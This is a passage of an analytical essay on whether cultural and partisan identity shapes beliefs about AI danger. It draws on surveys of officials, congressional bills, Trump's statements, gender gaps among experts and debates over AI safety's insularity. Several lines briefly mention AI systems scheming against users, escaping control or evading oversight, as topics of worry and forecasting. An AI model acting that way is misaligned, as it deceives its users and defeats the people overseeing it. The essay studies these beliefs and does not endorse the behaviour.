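Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Politicians disagree about whether to restrict AI, which is closer to the disputes that cultural cognition was meant to explain. If AI is dangerous, governments have a reason to regulate it, so the theory predicts that officials who dislike regulation will play down the danger and those who favour regulation will stress it. American politicians have long divided over climate change in this way. Many who oppose limits on fossil fuels also doubt that warming is a serious threat, although someone could accept the science and still think the limits too costly.

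The available studies of officials recorded party but not cultural worldview, so this section uses party as a proxy. If cultural cognition applies, Republicans and Democrats should disagree about how dangerous AI is. A split over AI laws is not enough to confirm this prediction. Republicans tend to be warier than Democrats of regulating any industry, so the parties would probably disagree about AI laws even if they agreed about the danger.

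### What local officials expect

The best direct evidence comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), in which Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. They surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. About 57% were Republicans and 36% Democrats. The officials said how they expected AI to affect 17 things between 2025 and 2050, including jobs, surveillance and the chance of a great power war. They also said whether the government should regulate AI and whether various policies would benefit the country.

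| Agree that the government should regulate AI | Democrats | Republicans | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75% | 43% | 10% |
| 2023 | 84% | 68% | 3% |

The last column uses the formula for yes-or-no answers and covers only Democrats and Republicans. The gap between the parties halved in a year, though the narrowing was not statistically significant in the researchers' main model.

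In that model, which also controlled for age, gender, race and education, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale of support for regulation. They differed significantly on only two of the 17 expected effects, physical health and quality of life. Republicans were more pessimistic on both by roughly a third of a point, the opposite of what cultural cognition predicts. The margin of error on these two comparisons was about 0.2 points, so a party gap over danger as wide as the one over regulation would very likely have shown up.

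The parties' policy disagreements also look more like old arguments about taxes and welfare than a dispute about AI. The parties differed by about 1.7 points on a universal basic income and 1.3 on higher corporate taxes, but only 0.6 on rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. They did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules.

Gender predicted expectations about as well as party did. Male officials were 0.25 to 0.31 points more optimistic than female officials about AI's effects on mental health, quality of life and the economy. White and non-white officials did not differ significantly, but only 114 identified as non-white, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

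This is fairly strong evidence that, in 2022 and 2023, local politicians could dislike regulation without denying the harms it was meant to prevent. It doesn't show whether the same is true for existential risk, because none of the 17 questions was about AI escaping human control or killing everyone. The researchers also counted "don't know" answers as neutral. When they estimated those answers instead, 21 more results across the whole analysis became statistically significant, and some of these may be party differences.

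### National politicians

Surveys of national legislators and their staff have mostly asked about policy. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic aides wanted both federal and state rules for AI, but an aide can want state rules for many reasons besides fear of AI. A 2023 YouGov survey of just over 100 British members of Parliament found almost no party difference in confidence in existing regulators. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that 7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour members thought regulators had the necessary expertise.

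Members of Congress divide much more sharply by party in their public statements. In mid-2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI and fewer than 15% critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% seemed critical and fewer than 15% positive. On these figures, party explains roughly 30% of the variance in whether a member counted as positive. It explained less than half a percent of the variance in whether Democratic and Republican voters expected AI to harm society.

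Some of that contrast comes from the method. Mathur often counted members as critical because they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards, and as positive because they wanted deregulation. The categories mix opinions of AI with opinions of government, on which the parties were already divided. Members could also ask to be moved to another category. Another dozen Democrats were in the critical group until Mathur emailed them and many of their offices objected that the label was too simple. So the categories partly reflect how members want voters and donors to see them.

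Speeches in other countries follow a similar pattern. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that party families differed little in how much they discussed the subject but a great deal in how they described it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear position presented AI as a threat to work, and fewer than one in three mentioned opportunities. Greens also mentioned threats more often than opportunities, while social democrats mentioned both about equally often. Speakers who described a threat mostly called for regulation, and those who described an opportunity mostly called for investment.

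Cultural cognition predicts that egalitarians who distrust industry would speak like this, but politicians who represent workers would too if they expected those workers to lose their jobs. A simple explanation based on economic anxiety fits the radical right less well. Its parties often appeal to people who feel left behind, yet its speakers did not take the lead in warning about jobs.

### Votes and bills

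President Trump's 2025 budget bill included a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In July the Republican-led Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, adopting an amendment by the Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). If Republicans' dislike of regulation had governed their votes, we would expect many to have supported the provision. White House advisers had backed it, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

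A senator who thought talk of extinction was absurd could easily have voted to strip the moratorium, so the vote does not show that 99 senators feared AI. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes, jobs and states' rights as the dissenting Republicans' reasons. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* adds that 17 Republican governors opposed the provision, and that Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version with exemptions before the deal collapsed.

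The bills of 2026 deal with catastrophe more directly. Their sponsors suggest that support for regulation leans Democratic without belonging to Democrats alone:

| Bill | Named sponsors | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin (Republicans), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and others | Independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
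| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies and possible limits on the pace of progress |

Obernolte said his bill would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December he was not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan was still talking to him. They judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills then under discussion, and it was the only one with a Republican sponsor.

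Obernolte may be no less worried than before. In June he and Trahan drafted a plan to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The December bills all leave stronger state laws in place, and a Republican who believes in the danger but wants a single national rule could reasonably have objected to that.

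### President Trump's statements

Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 include the clearest example of the predicted pattern, but also evidence against drawing strong conclusions from it. On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development or more oversight, he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) quotes him calling it "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". He opposed regulation, denied the danger that would justify it, and likened that danger to climate change.

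But only a day earlier, Trump had said he was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). In a November television interview, he said the risks could be managed and that he didn't "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) also reported that he was open to working with Democrats, who had just won control of Congress.

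On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, but news reports differ on his exact words. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he opposed "robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) says "globalist regulation". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strict American laws, while opposing "globalist" regulation might rule out only international ones.

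An election, a new Congress and a different audience can explain why one man's statements changed over two months, but a cultural worldview can't, because it is supposed to be stable. His administration also acted more strictly than he spoke. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and they described Schiff's approval system as a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

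### Why conduct reveals little about belief

Politicians vote and speak under pressures unrelated to how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose half of a party's legislators privately think AI is dangerous and half think it is safe. A safety bill comes up, and 90% of those who think AI is safe vote against it. So do 70% of those who think AI is dangerous, because of donors, party leaders or fear of China. The probability that a legislator who voted against the bill thinks AI is dangerous is then 70/(70 + 90), or 44%, only slightly below the 50% we would have assumed without knowing the vote.

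Each of these pressures could produce some of the observed conduct:

- **Lobbying.** Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry was putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections. This could explain why some Democrats avoid the label "critical". It doesn't explain the 99–1 vote, which the largest companies lost. Companies that ask for regulation may also want a mild version. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft the company had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.
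- **Rivalry with China.** Many Republicans and some Democrats told NOTUS that the United States must not fall behind, which is a reason to oppose restrictions even for those who fear AI.
- **Party discipline.** In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. The Democrat Seth Magaziner said that Trump's hands-off approach then set Congress back. Republicans who follow their president's lead would become less supportive of regulation even if their view of the danger stayed the same.
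- **Voters' opinion.** In early 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. This may help to explain the Senate vote and Trump's softer tone in November. It cannot explain why most Republicans in Congress prefer a light touch, since their own voters want more.

Local officials' survey answers are less exposed to these pressures. Most of the officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so few companies had reason to lobby them. Their answers are therefore better evidence of belief than speeches in Congress, but the survey is over three years old and was done before the national parties moved apart.

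### Could AI follow climate change?

Early agreement between the parties may not last. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining a climate treaty that would bind the United States but not developing countries. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still campaigned for a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. A few years later, very few leading Republicans supported one. The agreement between the parties in the 99–1 vote on AI could also fade.

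Data centres may speed this up by connecting AI to an existing party dispute. Senator Alan Armstrong, a Republican, told NOTUS that some Democrats were putting climate concerns ahead of winning the AI race. In his September posts, Trump also alleged a conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers". If people come to hear warnings about AI as another environmentalist complaint, identity-protective cognition could begin to affect how they judge those warnings.

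There are also reasons to expect a different outcome. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for slower AI development, whereas oil companies did not lead the calls for limits on oil. In September 2026 a coalition ranging from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity", in a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. The Democrats who objected to being called critical of AI were not treating criticism as part of their party's identity. Republicans seem more comfortable with a party line on AI than Democrats are.

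Repeated surveys could show whether beliefs about AI's danger are becoming a mark of party identity. The simplest approach would be to ask local officials the 2022 and 2023 questions again and add one about the probability of catastrophe. If only the party gap over regulation grew, the parties would be having an ordinary policy dispute. If Republicans also began to expect less harm than Democrats, that would fit cultural cognition much better. With about 500 officials in each survey, researchers could detect a change in the regulation gap only if it were at least roughly 11 percentage points, so they would need larger samples to detect a slower shift.

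Researchers could test whether party loyalty causes the change by telling a random half of the officials that Trump had called the danger a hoax, then asking everyone how likely various harms were. Republicans who lowered their estimates would be responding to the source, since they would have learned nothing new about AI. This would not prove that they were protecting their identity, because someone who trusts the president's judgement should also lower their estimate under Bayes' rule.

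A cheaper test would use existing records to check whether, within each party, members who vote against climate measures also dismiss the dangers of AI. Cultural cognition predicts that they do, even among Republicans who face the same president and the same pressure from party leaders. Researchers would still have to allow for donations and for how important energy and data centres are to each member's district.

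## What should a divided field do with explanations of its own beliefs?

Even a complete explanation of why some people fear AI and others don't would leave open whether AI is dangerous. Crawford may be right that some affluent white men worry about extinction because little else threatens them, but extinction could still be likely. LeCun's arguments could likewise be sound even if his job at Meta helped make him a sceptic. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and picturing a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

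It is harder to be so relaxed about one's own beliefs. If I learn that I would have believed something regardless of the evidence, my belief is no longer a sign that the evidence supports it.

### When the cause of a belief matters

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth that those from Harvard tended to reject, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this pattern disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

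Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when such a discovery should lower a person's confidence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it need not, because if Cohen has good reasons for his view, he can count himself lucky that his education led him to them. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence about their own reasoning. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital. Philosophers call evidence about how well a person has handled their evidence "higher-order evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists oxygen shortage, drugs, bias and fatigue among its sources.

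Vavova's main example is an imaginary experiment. You read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden cues to make half of the participants read the data that way. You can't reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore be in the other half. You have to judge your reliability on grounds independent of the belief and the arguments for it. The experimenters don't need to worry, because they have no particular reason to think that anyone gave them the cues. A person therefore needs a good independent reason to think that they are mistaken, beyond the mere possibility of bias, and should revise the belief only as far as that reason supports.

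This applies equally to people who fear AI and people who don't. Suppose two people put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and then read the same literature. One moves to 40% and the other to 1%. Each then learns of a 50% chance that their politics alone produced their reaction. If it did, they learned nothing from the reading and should return to 10%. Averaging the two possibilities gives 25% for the worried reader and 5.5% for the sceptic. If the chance that politics alone produced their reactions were only 10%, they would end up at 37% and 1.9%.

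The correction moves both readers toward their starting point, which makes the sceptic more worried. So explaining away someone's fear of AI does not show that the right estimate of the risk is close to zero. Agreement within a group does not remove the reason for doubt either. Vavova points out that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but everyone would still have reason to doubt their beliefs.

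### How much has anyone proved?

The size of the correction depends on how likely the suspected cause is to have produced the belief. Explained variance doesn't measure this likelihood. Gender explained only about 5% of the variance in whether Pew's AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect, but that doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that gender influenced a given expert.

In that survey, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected a positive effect. If gender caused the whole gap, and being a man never made anyone less optimistic, then 27 of every 63 optimistic men (43%) would have answered differently if they had been women. Likewise, 27 of every 64 women who did not expect a positive effect (42%) would have expected one if they had been men. An optimistic man and an unconvinced woman would therefore have almost equal reason to question their answers.

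But nobody has shown that gender caused the whole gap. If half of it arose because men and women work in different fields, both percentages would halve. For cultural worldview and P(doom), researchers have not even established a correlation among specialists, so we can't do this calculation. A specialist who learns about Kahan's theory has a reason to check how they reached their estimate, but hardly any yet to change it.

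### Could a gap between groups be information?

An influence is irrelevant, in Vavova's sense, only if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A person's position in society sometimes does have a bearing, because it affects what they get to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes much recent feminist work on knowledge as an attempt to understand how interests affect people's evidence. According to standpoint theory, one version of this work, people with little power can learn things about an institution that those who run it tend to miss. For example, a man arrested because face recognition software misidentified him learns something about the software that its developers may not know.

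Technical AI safety offers a similar argument. An AI system that maximises a rough measure of what people want may badly damage anything the measure leaves out. At a Stanford workshop, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that the formal results behind this worry are also a reason to involve more people in developing AI, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Designers are more likely to leave out the interests of people they never consult. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise recommends that users, people affected by the research and the workers who label training data help set the field's goals.

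Pew's results fit this view in one respect. Female experts worried much more than male experts about biased decisions, which may harm women more, but not about job losses. Men who discounted the women's answers as timidity might therefore be ignoring evidence. The argument is weaker for extinction, which nobody has experienced. It can also support either side, since an engineer who has watched a company act on safety warnings has evidence that outsiders lack, and so does one who has watched a company ignore them. Belonging to a group also doesn't guarantee relevant experience, since many women have never knowingly dealt with a biased system.

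If women worry more because they know more, the gap should narrow once men have the same facts. If it persists, differences in values or in how people reason become more likely explanations. In the 1990s, toxicologists judged identical animal data, which came close to such a test, and their answers showed only weak signs of a gender gap.

### Should women's answers count for more?

Whether a gap reflects information or bias also matters when someone boils experts' opinions down to one number. Pew reported that 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect, but about three-quarters of its sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would be

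0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%

A majority would become a minority without anyone changing their mind. The margin of error would be nearly four points even if the sample were random, so it would be unwise to claim that most experts are not optimistic.

Whether to reweight the responses by gender depends on how the result will be used. An estimate of the profession's current views should weight women by their share of the profession, which nobody knows exactly. Weighting men and women equally is appropriate for predicting the views of an advisory panel that is half women, as long as the women who join it think like those who answered Pew's survey.

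Reweighting to get closer to the truth about AI needs a stronger justification. If women's answers reflect knowledge that men lack, 49.5% still gives too much weight to the men, whereas 56% was already too low if those answers reflect an error. An even split is best only if each group knows something the other doesn't, or if the two groups err by similar amounts in opposite directions, and Pew's survey can't show whether either is true.

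There is also no obvious reason to reweight only by gender. In the same survey, 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected a positive effect, and weighting the two groups equally gives 59%. An analyst who chose the characteristic after seeing the answers could move the total up or down. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the weights in advance and publishing the unweighted figure as well.

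### Is the safety field too narrow?

Critics have applied a similar argument to AI safety in the narrow sense. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

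Ahmed has been more pointed in interviews. On Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that members came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and some philosophy, and had "very limited ways of knowing", although most of those she interviewed were very earnest. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast discussion published by Hendrix (2024), she contrasted the field with areas where researchers disclose industry funding, and said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down links to effective altruism. Another guest, Torres, complained that white men had designed the movement's vision of the future, but Ahmed's criticism is about shared ideas, money and networks, which could narrow a field whatever its members' race or gender.

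None of this shows that the community is wrong about AI, and Ahmed and colleagues did not compare its forecasts with anyone else's. But it does affect how much weight its agreement deserves. Suppose 100 people each estimate a risk. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates cancels most of the errors. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.2, because everyone read the same books and talks to the same friends, the average is only as accurate as that of

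100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 5

independent people. The correlation here is invented, but the point holds for any close group, including sceptics who all learned forecasting in the same way.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how such a correlation might arise. Researchers in the field often live with, date and hire one another, and many depend on a few funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. The article quotes researchers who fear that colleagues worried about AI will read too much into signs that a system is scheming against its users.

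People in the field have replied with practical reasons for working in a close network. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Another researcher said that hiring people he already knew saved him from vetting strangers. These are good reasons, but they don't make the errors of the network's members any more independent.

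Another reply is that the field is broader than its critics think. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a large amount of work on practical problems with current systems, such as making them robust to deliberate attacks. This is a fair answer to anyone who equates all of AI safety with fear of extinction. But the review covered AI safety broadly, while Ahmed and colleagues studied one community within it, so both descriptions can be accurate. Members of that community may share many assumptions, but they still disagree about how likely disaster is. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of it, while Christiano puts the chance at 22%.

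### Does argument change minds?

If beliefs about AI depended only on identity, arguments would not change them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the best before-and-after evidence, from a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

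About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, 29 people moved up and six moved down. The changes depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

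| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if people were learning, because newcomers had the most to learn. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject were no more or less worried than the others. But newcomers may also be easier to sway with a weak argument, and the survey can't distinguish learning from persuasion of that kind. It had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares also co-wrote the study. The fall among self-described experts came from only two people.

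The audience was also self-selected. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's average estimate was 34 points above that of AI researchers in 2023. That gap is more than five times the change during the event, so self-selection probably mattered much more than the talk.

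Other tests found even less movement. Field's short readings had no clear effect, and eight weeks of debate barely changed the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics. Arguments therefore seem to move newcomers somewhat but committed opponents very little, which makes the order in which people hear them important. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newcomers to hear a worried speaker or a sceptical one first and the other a week later, then comparing their final estimates. If these still depended on who spoke first, many people in the field would be in Cohen's position.

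### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Nobody can say whether the cultural explanation applies to specialists unless expert surveys measure worldview, though measuring it would not reduce disagreement. The worldview questions would add only a few minutes to a survey that AI Impacts or Pew already runs. They should come last, so that they don't remind people of their politics before they estimate the danger.

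**Publishing results for subgroups** has already proved useful, since Pew's breakdown by gender revealed a gap not visible in the overall figure. Also breaking results down by field could show how much of that gap remains among people who do similar work. The main danger is reading too much into small groups, such as Pew's roughly 20 Black experts. Releasing anonymised data would let others check the findings, if the groups are large enough to protect people's privacy.

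**Recruiting beyond personal networks** has a good argument behind it but little direct evidence. In the example of 100 people, lowering the correlation between errors from 0.2 to 0.1 would nearly double the number of independent opinions, from about five to nine. But outsiders add less if they have to adopt the field's assumptions to get hired. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims. That could help even if recruitment didn't change, though the paper doesn't show that it would.

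**Joint work between opponents** improves understanding more than it produces agreement, as the eight-week debate showed. Bringing opponents together at an event may achieve less. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that attempts to connect the two camps at a conference meant to unite them "didn't quite work this year". Giving them a shared task, such as designing an experiment whose result both sides agree in advance to accept, seems more promising.

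**Scoring short-term forecasts** comes closest to what Vavova asks for, a check on people's reliability that doesn't assume they are right about the disputed question. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event occurs, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Over many questions, the scores show whose judgement has been more accurate.

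Such records can expose large errors. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. People who made that mistake have reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI improves, but the mistake is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would escape control. The sceptics and worried experts in the institute's project gave almost the same forecast of AI's capabilities by 2100, so they could score similarly on capability questions for years and still disagree about extinction. Questions about whether AI systems evade oversight, and how quickly companies and governments respond, would test more of what divides them.
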